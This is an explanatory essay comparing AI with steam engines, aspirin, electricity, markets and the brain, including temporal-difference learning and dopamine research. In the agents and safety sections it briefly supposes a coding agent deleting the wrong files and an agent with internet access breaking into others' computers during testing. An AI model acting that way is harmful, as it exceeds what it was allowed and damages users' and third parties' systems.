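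In 1763 Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, began to repair a model of Newcomen's engine. He noticed that a little steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. Joseph Black, a chemist at the university, had recently discovered why. Water takes in a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, without getting any hotter, and gives that heat back when the steam condenses. In modern units, a kilogram of steam releases about 2,260 kilojoules as it condenses, while heating a kilogram of water from 10°C to 100°C takes about 377, and

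2,260 / 377 ≈ 6.

In 1765 Watt had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines did the same work as the earlier ones with roughly a quarter of the coal.

Some people therefore object that science did come first where it mattered. They say the engine was a niche tool for draining mines until Watt added the condenser, which depended on Black's measurements of heat. But Watt later wrote that Black's theory had not suggested the condenser to him, though he had learned a lot from Black about heat and how to reason. Either way, Watt had good measurements but no general theory. Carnot published his analysis in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson stated the laws of thermodynamics in 1850 and 1851, nearly 140 years after Newcomen's engine.

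The theory was still worth having. If an engine takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, the largest fraction of the heat it can turn into work is

1 − T₂/T₁.

With a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is about 16 per cent. Newcomen's engines achieved about 1 per cent or less. Engineers could improve an engine by trial and error, but they needed the formula to work out how much improvement was left. They could also see from it that hotter steam would raise the limit.

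Aspirin is a similar case from medicine. In 1763 a clergyman, Edward Stone, reported to the Royal Society that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about fifty people. In 1897 a chemist at the German company Bayer made a pure form of a related compound, acetylsalicylic acid, which the company began selling as aspirin in 1899. Nobody knew how it worked for another 72 years, until the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and inflammation.

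That gap harmed patients. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, so aspirin can cause bleeding there, and doctors saw the damage decades before they could explain it. They were also slow to recognize a major benefit. Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, was recommending aspirin to prevent heart attacks by 1950, but large trials didn't show that it saves lives after a heart attack until the 1980s.

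A worse harm was Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that strikes children recovering from flu or chickenpox. The United States recorded 555 cases in 1980. Around that time, researchers compared children who had the syndrome with children who had caught the same infections without developing it, and found that the first group had taken aspirin far more often. Vane's explanation was about ten years old by then, but researchers discovered the danger by counting cases rather than from his explanation. Officials warned parents, and by the late 1980s there were fewer than 40 cases a year.

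Both histories support LeCun's main point, since people would have lost a great deal by refusing to use steam or aspirin until a theory explained them. But his examples are all successes, and they don't show when, or whether, a theory of neural networks will come. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years, and no theory ever vindicated the practice. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* mostly agrees with LeCun and adds that people built ships for millennia before physicists wrote down the equations of fluid flow, but it also warns that alchemy "overpromised and underdelivered".

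The dispute came back in 2023, when the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that LeCun had the history wrong. He argued that engineers built telescopes, steam engines and dams on natural science they already understood, while language models "are bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". Newcomen's engine is a counterexample to his historical claim, but dams fit it well. Doubling the depth of the water quadruples the total force on each metre of a dam's width, so an engineer can calculate what a larger dam must withstand before anyone builds it. AI developers have no equally good way to predict what a larger model will be able to do. They can forecast its average loss fairly well, but GPT-3 showed that average loss is a poor guide to a model's abilities.

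AI developers are therefore in roughly Watt's position, and have to rely on measurement where they lack theory. LeCun's comparison justifies continuing to use and improve a method that works, but not skipping the tests. The history of aspirin shows that a harm can go unnoticed for decades when nobody looks for it.

### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about what happens after a technology works. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not saying that AI will be unimportant. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. They distinguish four stages:

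1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies use the method to build products, such as a program that helps lawyers search documents.
3. Adoption: a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society, and firms, habits and laws change to suit it.

Each stage has its own speed limits, so new methods can arrive every few months while their economic effects take decades. According to *Lab vs. Life*, the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo has spent about 20 years developing self-driving cars because it has to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

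In another example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool's test results partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Narayanan and Kapoor think errors like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt complex models slowly.

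People who hold this view cite electricity as their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, and the cramped buildings arranged around them, so they saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to hire, train and supervise workers differently, and they learned how by experiment.

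A new technology also starts out in a small part of the economy, as the IMF (2025) points out about steam. Roughly,

contribution to national productivity growth = sector's share of the economy × productivity growth in that sector.

Productivity in a small sector can grow quickly with little effect on the national figure. If it rises by 10 per cent a year in a sector that makes up 2 per cent of the economy, that adds only 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth.

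This is a much better argument than "past technologies spread slowly, so AI will too" because it includes a cause. The large gains depend on reorganising work, and people do that slowly. The comparison should therefore hold only where AI's benefits also depend on reorganisation.

### How well the forecast fits so far

Output and employment fit the forecast. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. The numbers and wages of radiologists, whom people had expected AI to replace, were still rising.

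These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but they don't help much in deciding whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their main opponents are right, because both sides would have expected roughly ordinary growth in early 2026. The opponents expect the great change to come once AI systems can do most of the work of building better AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought AI systems had a 60 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2028.

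Figures on use are more informative if they measure how much people use AI and not just whether they have tried it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which amounts to assuming that AI makes an hour of work about 25 per cent more productive. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent of adults after three years, but they were expensive, so the comparison does not show that people now change how they work more quickly.

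In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. They take this as evidence of slow diffusion. But they report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that chose the model automatically. OpenAI removed the obstacle with one product change, and users did not have to learn anything.

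Neural networks spread through speech recognition in the same way. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement, basically every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network. A few companies replaced one component of a product, and their customers kept talking to their phones as before.

Programming is the hardest case for the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI had not removed the need for people to write large amounts of code by hand, and gave the software behind social media feeds as an example. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replied in 2026 that events had already proved this wrong. She wrote that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90 per cent of its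 own code. The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much more a company produces. But if she is right, some programmers changed their daily work within a year or so, faster than the history of electricity would suggest.

Programming suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check much of the work, mistakes are often easy to undo, and the people who build the tools also use them. Hospitals have none of these advantages. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

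The forecast also depends on which precedent is chosen, which is the reference class problem again. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example but that others deserve equal weight. Productivity grew rapidly after the Second World War without a radical new technology driving it, and the boom that computers produced in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. The electricity precedent suggests a large gain after a long wait, whereas the computer precedent suggests a brief one. Both involve slow reorganisation, so they are better evidence that the benefits will be delayed than of how large they will be.

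The comparison could fail because an AI system may be able to do part of the work of reorganising a business, such as rewriting its software or training its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, laws restrict the sharing of medical records, and somebody must still test new drugs on people. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

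### Print, markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models should be compared with writing, print and internet search rather than with steam and electricity, because they let people use information that other people have accumulated. They also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which compress information into a new form that people can act on.

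This view's clearest example is a price. Suppose frost destroys part of the coffee crop. The price of coffee rises, and buyers around the world drink a little less of it, most without having heard of the frost. The price compresses a huge number of facts into one number. This loses information, since nobody could work out from the price alone that there had been a frost, but the price is still useful. Election results and official statistics compress information in a similar way. On this view, a language model compresses written culture much as prices compress facts about the economy, so a person who asks a chatbot to write a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

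Farrell and colleagues use the comparison to identify problems that people often miss when they think of AI systems as intelligent machines. One is that people can neglect whatever a summary leaves out. Central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the 2008 financial crisis were building. Language models reproduce common patterns better than rare ones, so they might make writing and thought more uniform. Nineteenth-century thinkers had similar arguments about markets. John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of life, while Max Weber later feared that economic and bureaucratic organisation would make everyone alike. Farrell and colleagues do not claim to know whether AI will make people more alike, but they suggest that developers could build systems that preserve a wider range of perspectives.

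They also expect a conflict over money. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit more when they pay less for the writing. A company that trains a model on other people's work has the same incentive. This inference is sound whatever happens inside the model, because it depends only on who produces the information, who distributes it and who gets paid.

The remedies developed for earlier technologies and institutions are useful for the same reason. Print eventually gained editors, peer review and libel law, and banking gained deposit insurance. People had to campaign for these, often for a long time, and keep revising them. Lawmakers can consider similar arrangements for AI, but somebody still has to check whether each one would work.

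The comparison is weaker for AI systems that act. Companies now sell coding agents that can work for hours on their own, running a program, reading the error messages and deciding what to try next, none of which a library catalogue does. Yet Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were not intelligent agents any more than library catalogues or the web are, and that making them larger would not change this, though they allowed that other systems might one day be agents. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

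An AI system can do damage without motives of its own, though proponents of this view may be right that it has none. For example, a coding agent may delete the wrong files while pursuing a goal a user gave it. The description of a model as a summary of human culture also fits its first stage of training better than the later reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behavior succeeds.

Defenders of the comparison could answer that bureaucracies act too, since a tax office can seize someone's car without any one official planning it. But a tax office acts through officials, who can refuse orders and be questioned in court. Many of the remedies that Farrell and colleagues list depend on such people. For a coding agent working overnight, the nearest equivalents are the company that built it and the customer who switched it on. The comparison is therefore useful for asking who should be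 responsible, but it offers little help in predicting what the agent will do.

### From slow adoption to safe systems

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that AI itself is a tool people can remain in control of. The history of electricity does not support this. Electric motors spread slowly because factories were hard to reorganise, and they were easy to control because they could not choose what to do. The two facts are unrelated. As oliviahelens argues, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what they are adopting, so finding that AI also spreads slowly would not show that it is easy to control.

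Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that the two questions are separate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that their economic arguments barely overlap with their safety arguments, and that a reader could consistently accept one set without the other.

Slow adoption could still make AI safer in a more limited way, by giving people time to find problems before hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a version of this when they argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That is true of a faulty sepsis predictor, which harms nobody until a hospital uses it. But an agent with internet access can break into other people's computers while its developers are still testing it, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not prevent that.

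## The view that the brain is the best available reference

Many researchers think that anyone looking for a guide to AI should start with the human brain because brains, like AI systems and unlike steam engines or markets, can hold a conversation and write a computer program. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so engineers should look closely at the brain, the one design that certainly does.

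### What the existence proof establishes

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use. Hassabis and colleagues call it the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Just as birds show that heavier-than-air flight is possible, the brain shows that a physical object can have general intelligence without using as much power as a town.

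The existence proof applies to AI only if intelligence depends on how the brain processes information and a computer could do the same processing. Most AI researchers accept both conditions. But someone who believes that thinking requires the chemistry of living cells can accept the existence proof and still deny that a computer will ever think. For particular abilities, such as writing programs, existing AI systems are now better evidence than the brain, because they already have those abilities.

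The existence proof also doesn't show that computer chips could match the brain on 20 watts, that gradient descent would find a way to do it, or when anyone will succeed. The 20 watts is only the cost of running a brain that already exists. Running one for its first 20 years takes about

20 watts × 175,000 hours = 3,500 kilowatt-hours,

and this leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain before it learned anything.

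The argument about where to search is weaker than the existence proof. If good designs are rare, a working example is valuable, but engineers can copy only what neuroscientists have learned about it. There may also be good designs that look nothing like a brain.

### What engineers took from neuroscience

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both are active, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units could compute logical functions, but the networks did not learn.

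Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, added learning in 1958 with a machine called the perceptron. After each example, it adjusted the weight on every input x:

w ← w + η(correct answer − given answer) · x

If the correct output is 1 but the unit outputs 0, the difference is 1, and the weights on the active inputs go up. If the output is correct, the difference is 0 and the weights stay the same. Modern training also adjusts weights to reduce errors, but in networks with many layers.

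Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells, which responded to an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, and "complex" cells, which responded to the same angle over a range of places, as if combining the outputs of several simple cells. Engineers built this arrangement into the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image and then pools neighbouring results.

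Applying the same filter across a whole image saves many parameters. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel needs 10,000 weights, and a layer of 10,000 such units needs 100 million. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights, however many places the network applies it. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) explain in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that a network that learns to detect a feature in one place can then detect it everywhere. This suits vision because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture, but it wouldn't suit smell.

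Hassabis and colleagues also list later borrowings. DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games stored its experiences and learned from them again, an idea that came from theories about how the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, works with the cortex. The inventors of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, took the idea from the randomness in how real neurons fire.

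Two of the main ingredients of today's language models owe much less to the brain. One is backpropagation, which Doerig and colleagues say is not biologically plausible in its standard form. To send errors backward, the algorithm needs the exact weight of every connection along the way, and nobody has shown how a neuron could get this information. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were among the first to recognize the importance of backpropagation, but they had not found it in a brain.

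The other is the transformer, which Doerig and colleagues count among the designs whose architecture differs from the brain's. Its "attention" layers have some connection with neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues describe earlier networks that took a series of glimpses of an image, as primates shift their attention from place to place. Related mechanisms improved machine translation, and the transformer came out of that work. But a transformer's attention layer weighs all the earlier positions in a text at once, rather than attending to a few places in turn as a primate does.

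So the brain has been a good source of ideas to try. It's hard to say how good, because the list contains only successes, and nobody has counted the ideas from neuroscience that engineers tried and dropped. Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and say that in engineering only what works matters. The history also can't show that a finished AI system works like a brain, especially when the system depends heavily on the transformer and backpropagation.

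### Why similar problems may have similar solutions

Another argument for using the brain as a reference is that a brain and an artificial network that learn the same task under similar constraints may arrive at similar solutions, even if nobody copied the brain. Octopuses and humans, for example, separately evolved eyes in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. Their last common ancestor had nothing so elaborate, but there are only a few good ways to form a sharp image.

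The case for using the brain as a reference relies on a shared problem leading to similar solutions, so it is weaker when a problem has many good solutions. Even vision has more than one, since insects see with compound eyes, which have many small lenses.

Convolutional networks provide some evidence for the argument. Engineers make the network's filters small but don't choose what they detect. After training on photographs, the first layer usually contains detectors for edges at various angles, much like the simple cells Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. Edges are an efficient way for both brains and computers to describe natural scenes. Constraints seem to matter as well. Doerig and colleagues report that training on low-resolution images makes a network a better match for the visual cortex of mice, which have poor eyesight.

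But brains have constraints that most artificial networks lack, such as having to run on little energy and keep their wiring short. Doerig and colleagues also note that newer vision networks became better at their tasks but not at predicting how neurons fire, which suggests that engineers were finding solutions the brain doesn't use.

The argument is weaker for language models, because a child and a language model have different tasks. The model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, while the child hears far fewer words and also has to learn to walk, eat and get on with other people. We might still expect similar solutions to the parts they share, such as working out whom "she" refers to in a sentence.

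### Using networks as models of the brain

Doerig and colleagues defend a research programme, which they call neuroconnectionism, that uses artificial neural networks to test ideas about brains. A researcher chooses a network's architecture, training data, objective and learning rule as hypotheses about how a brain region is wired, what it learns from, what it is for, and how its connections change. The researcher then trains the network, gives the same pictures or sounds to the network and to a person or animal, and compares the results.

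Early vision networks passed signals in one direction only, from the image to the answer. The brain's visual areas also send signals backward and sideways. When researchers added such connections, the networks better matched both behaviour and the later part of the neurons' responses. This is evidence that the extra connections do something important in the brain. Researchers also trained networks without labels, after critics objected that nobody needs millions of labelled pictures to learn to see. These networks matched the brain as well as the older ones, or better.

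Doerig and colleagues borrow their standard of success from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He thought that researchers in a programme share a core of assumptions that they don't test directly, and test a surrounding "belt" of hypotheses instead. For example, when planets didn't follow the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it keeps producing new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it doesn't.

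Neuroconnectionism's central claim is that artificial networks are the best way to understand what the brain computes. Doerig and colleagues therefore call the networks' failures signposts rather than roadblocks. When a small change to a picture fools a network but not a person, they conclude that the network lacks some mechanism and look for it.

This could become an excuse for never giving up. Large enough neural networks can provably approximate practically any function, so a researcher who keeps adjusting them should eventually find one that fits the data. Fitting existing data is therefore weak support for the core, and new predictions matter much more.

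Researchers have used artificial neural networks to describe and control the responses of neurons. One region of the monkey's visual cortex contained a "no-man's land" of cells, and nobody could describe what they responded to. Bao and colleagues took a network trained to classify objects, reduced the activity of its late layers to a few dimensions, and found that these cells responded along the same dimensions. Other researchers used networks to design images that made chosen neurons fire more strongly than natural images did. Controlling a neuron this way is better evidence that the network captures its behaviour than a correlation between the two.

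This work uses networks as analogies for the brain, so its successes are mainly evidence about brains. Researchers also choose or build many of these networks to resemble a particular brain region. A network that models the monkey's visual cortex well therefore provides little evidence about a commercial language model.

### Temporal-difference learning

The most successful transfer between the two fields concerns learning from reward. A rat that reaches a dead end in a maze may have taken the wrong turn many steps earlier, and has to work out which turn it was. A program learning to play a board game has the same problem when it loses. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explains how an algorithm called temporal-difference learning handles this problem.

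The idea came from experiments on animals. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then adds a sound, and food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The rat already expected the food because of the light, so it had no error to learn from. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this kind of learning into an algorithm.

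The algorithm estimates all the reward still to come, and gives later rewards less weight:

V(t) = expected value of r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward in step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The learner could wait for all the rewards to arrive before correcting its estimate, but it would have to remember every step along the way. It can avoid this because V(t) should on average equal r(t) + γV(t+1). The difference between the two is the prediction error:

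δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

A positive error means that things are going better than the learner predicted. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t)

Suppose a light comes on and, one step later, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let all predictions start at zero. The prediction before the light stays at zero because the learner can't tell when the light will come on.

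| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error one step later | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and the error of 1 raises the prediction just before it to 0.5. On the second trial the error at the juice is only half as large, but the rise in the prediction one step earlier now produces an error too. Over many trials the error moves back to the light, the earliest reliable sign of juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

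### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz had been recording dopamine neurons in monkeys. These cells lie deep in the brain and release the chemical dopamine in many other regions. In one experiment, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received juice. Before training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

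This is the pattern in the table. Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error δ. The signal would reach other parts of the brain and adjust the connections that make predictions there.

Schultz had made many of the recordings before the theory existed, so their agreement with it was weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. Schultz and colleagues also described newer experiments in which juice came half a second early or late. The cells fired again in both cases, but they paused at the usual time only if the juice was late. The simple version in the table doesn't quite fit this, because it would still predict juice at the usual time after early juice, which would cause a pause. Theorists later revised how the model keeps track of time.

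Schultz and colleagues made further predictions that other laboratories could check. If one light always precedes a second light and then juice, the burst should move to the first light. If the experimenter then leaves out the second light, the cells should pause at the moment it was due.

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. Researchers can now switch dopamine neurons on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida) reviews several optogenetic studies that support the theory. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes another supporting experiment, in which researchers replaced mice's water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres.

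### A newer algorithm tested in mice

Standard temporal-difference learning predicts only the average reward. Computer scientists later developed a version, distributional reinforcement learning, that learns the whole range of possible rewards and how likely each one is. It can improve the performance of some AI systems twofold or more. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked whether brains also learn this way.

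The new version has many predictors. Each one multiplies positive errors by its own rate α⁺ and negative errors by another rate α⁻. Suppose that a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor settles where its upward and downward corrections balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10 · α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

If the two rates are equal, the predictor settles at the average, 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, it settles at 7.5, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 would then be higher than two of these predictions and lower than the optimistic one. Under the standard theory, all dopamine neurons should give the same signal about whether a reward is better or worse than expected, whereas under the distributional theory their signals should differ, and each neuron should differ in a consistent way.

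Dabney and colleagues tested this on a Harvard laboratory's existing recordings of 40 dopamine neurons in six mice. The mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. When the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 cells fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 significantly below it. To check that the differences between cells weren't noise, the researchers split the data in half and used each half to estimate the drop size at which each cell's response changed from negative to positive. The estimates from one half predicted those from the other.

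The researchers also confirmed a more specific prediction, that the cells that responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones would be the optimistic ones. They then used the cells' responses to reconstruct the approximate distribution of drop sizes that the mice had received.

The sample was small and the data were old, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a separate task with mice, each smell signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 responded optimistically to the 50 per cent smell and 9 pessimistically, whereas chance alone would produce about three such cells in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar differences between neurons in another region of the brain in primates. Earlier researchers had noticed variation among dopamine neurons but mostly treated it as measurement error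 or an incidental finding, and one team mentioned it only in a footnote.

In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020), Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say the finding makes them more confident that AI research is on the right track. It helps engineers only modestly, because they had already measured how well the algorithm performs. Neuroscientists gained more, since the algorithm gave them a reason to look at differences they had been averaging away.

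### How secure the dopamine theory is

Some neuroscientists now doubt the theory. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an alternative that Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022. In their account, an animal learns by looking back from a reward to the events before it, whereas in temporal-difference learning the animal looks forward from a cue.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that animals learned proportionally more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so the total time they needed to learn stayed the same even when the number of rewards varied 20-fold. This is a further difficulty because the standard algorithm uses a fixed learning rate, so more rewards in the same time should produce more learning.

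Other results favour the theory. According to *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, new experiments showed that dopamine does signal prediction errors if researchers account for what the animal believes about the task. The Transmitter reports that the dispute is partly about whether to revise the theory or discard it. Critics point to new data that the theory can't explain, and defenders reply that the alternatives can't explain the old data.

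The comparison has been very useful, even if the theory turns out to need replacing. Schultz and colleagues identified a quantity, δ, gave a formula for it, and named the cells that might carry it, so anyone could work out when those cells should fire and check. The broader claim that brains and machines both learn from reward would have fit almost any result. Their proposal meets Norton's demand for a fact that makes the source and the target behave alike. The many differences between a neuron and a computer chip didn't weaken the comparison, because the formula doesn't depend on what the learner is made of.

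### What a shared learning rule leaves open

For the same reason, a shared learning rule implies little about anatomy. Hassabis and colleagues want to learn what the brain computes and by what procedure, and regard the biological machinery as less relevant. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate weight for each moment after the light, but admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents time. An AI system could use the same rule without containing anything like a dopamine neuron.

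The rule also does not imply any experience. A reader can fill in the table above with a pencil, and the −1 in its last row is not a feeling of disappointment. Whatever connects prediction errors with feelings in animals is not part of the formula.

The rule doesn't determine goals either. Schultz and colleagues observe that engineered systems face the same challenges as animals, except that design goals determine what counts as reward or punishment. In the formula, r(t) can stand for juice, points in a game or a customer's approval. We can expect a system that learned this way to favour whatever earned reward in training, but we have to look at the training to find out what that was. A monkey's liking for juice comes from its body and depends on how thirsty it is, whereas a backgammon program's reward for winning is set by a line of code that a programmer could change to reward losing.

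## The view that the brain is too poorly understood to serve as a reference

An analogy works best when people understand the thing used for comparison better than the thing being explained. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, thinks scientists still know very little about how brains work. His book *The Idea of the Brain* (2020) describes how scientists have explained the brain by comparing it to machines for about 350 years. If he is right, people who compare AI to the brain are explaining AI with something that is also poorly understood.

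### The brain as the latest machine

In 1665 the Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno argued that the brain is a machine and that scientists should "dismantle it piece by piece" (quoted in *Peak Brain*, Los Angeles Review of Books). The machines of his day ran on water pressure or clockwork. René Descartes had admired the water-driven figures in the royal gardens and proposed a hydraulic theory of the nerves. Nineteenth-century scientists compared the brain to a telegraph network and then to a telephone exchange, which seemed to explain how behaviour can be flexible. Since the 1950s the usual comparison has been with a computer. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015) adds two failed comparisons, Sigmund Freud's with a steam engine and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram's with a holographic storage device.

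In 1951, the neuroscientist Karl Lashley argued against comparing the brain to any machine, using Descartes as a warning. Mind Matters' *The Mind Is the Opposite of a Computer* (2020) takes the passage from Cobb, who is less severe. TÜV SÜD's *Genealogy of the brain*, which sets out the same history, grants that each comparison led to new experiments and that the brain is more like a computer than a clock. But scientists who hold on to one comparison ask only the questions it suggests. Brains evolved as parts of bodies over more than 500 million years, so there is little reason to expect them to work like something an engineer designed.

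This history makes some comparisons between brains and AI circular. The neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia argues that researchers first described the brain in computer terms, which made it easy to call computers brain-like. For example, engineers built artificial networks from McCulloch and Pitts's description of neurons as switches. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Cobb calls this description "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Someone who observes that brains and AI systems are both networks of simple switches has partly rediscovered McCulloch and Pitts's assumption.

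The circularity affects only similarities that come from how the brain is described. The dopamine neurons Schultz recorded would have fired at the same moments whatever metaphor he had in mind.

The essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* draws the opposite lesson from Cobb's history. It argues that people kept comparing the brain to clockwork, telephone exchanges and computers because these machines can carry out a procedure for processing information, as the brain does. One reader adds that nobody compared the brain to an aeroplane when aeroplanes were the newest technology. The essay supports its claim with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces most of the neurons in the central nervous system with radio links to a fast enough computer running the right program. The surgeon leaves only the 0.2 per cent or so that deal directly with the outside world, for example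 by detecting light or making muscles contract. According to the essay, the person would get on as well as before. Nobody could do the same with a kidney, because a computer cannot concentrate urine.

The Transmitter's essay *The brain in theory* argues that the brain is literally a computer. Some critics object that nobody can program it, but the essay compares the brain to a mechanical adding machine, which follows a procedure even though nobody can reprogram it. The essay may well be right, and the fact that earlier metaphors for the brain were abandoned doesn't refute it. But it concedes that science does not yet know which algorithm the brain runs. Knowing only that two systems both run algorithms, as a chess program and a tax program do, lets us infer almost nothing about one from the other.

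### What neuroscientists know about neurons

Neuroscientists understand the electrical pulse of a single neuron very well. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations describing how sodium and potassium ions crossing the cell's membrane produce the pulse, and calculated its shape and speed from measurements on squid nerves.

It is harder to say what a whole neuron computes. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers trained deep artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They estimated that a network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

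Neurons also carry information in several ways. A maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the maggot's body stretches, so researchers can measure the stretch by recording the neuron. Other neurons use the pattern or timing of their pulses, and some pass electric current directly to their neighbours. Chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole groups of neurons respond for seconds or minutes, so the same cells can do different things at different times. Even in the cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, neuromodulators select different circuits from among the cells' connections.

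The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections between neurons strengthen with use, and later experiments found connections that behave roughly this way. But when a person misses a tennis ball, Hebb's rule doesn't explain how the brain finds the connections responsible among around 100 trillion. Backpropagation solves this problem for artificial networks. Dopamine can signal that an outcome was worse than expected, which may be part of the brain's solution, but this signal doesn't identify which connections caused the outcome.

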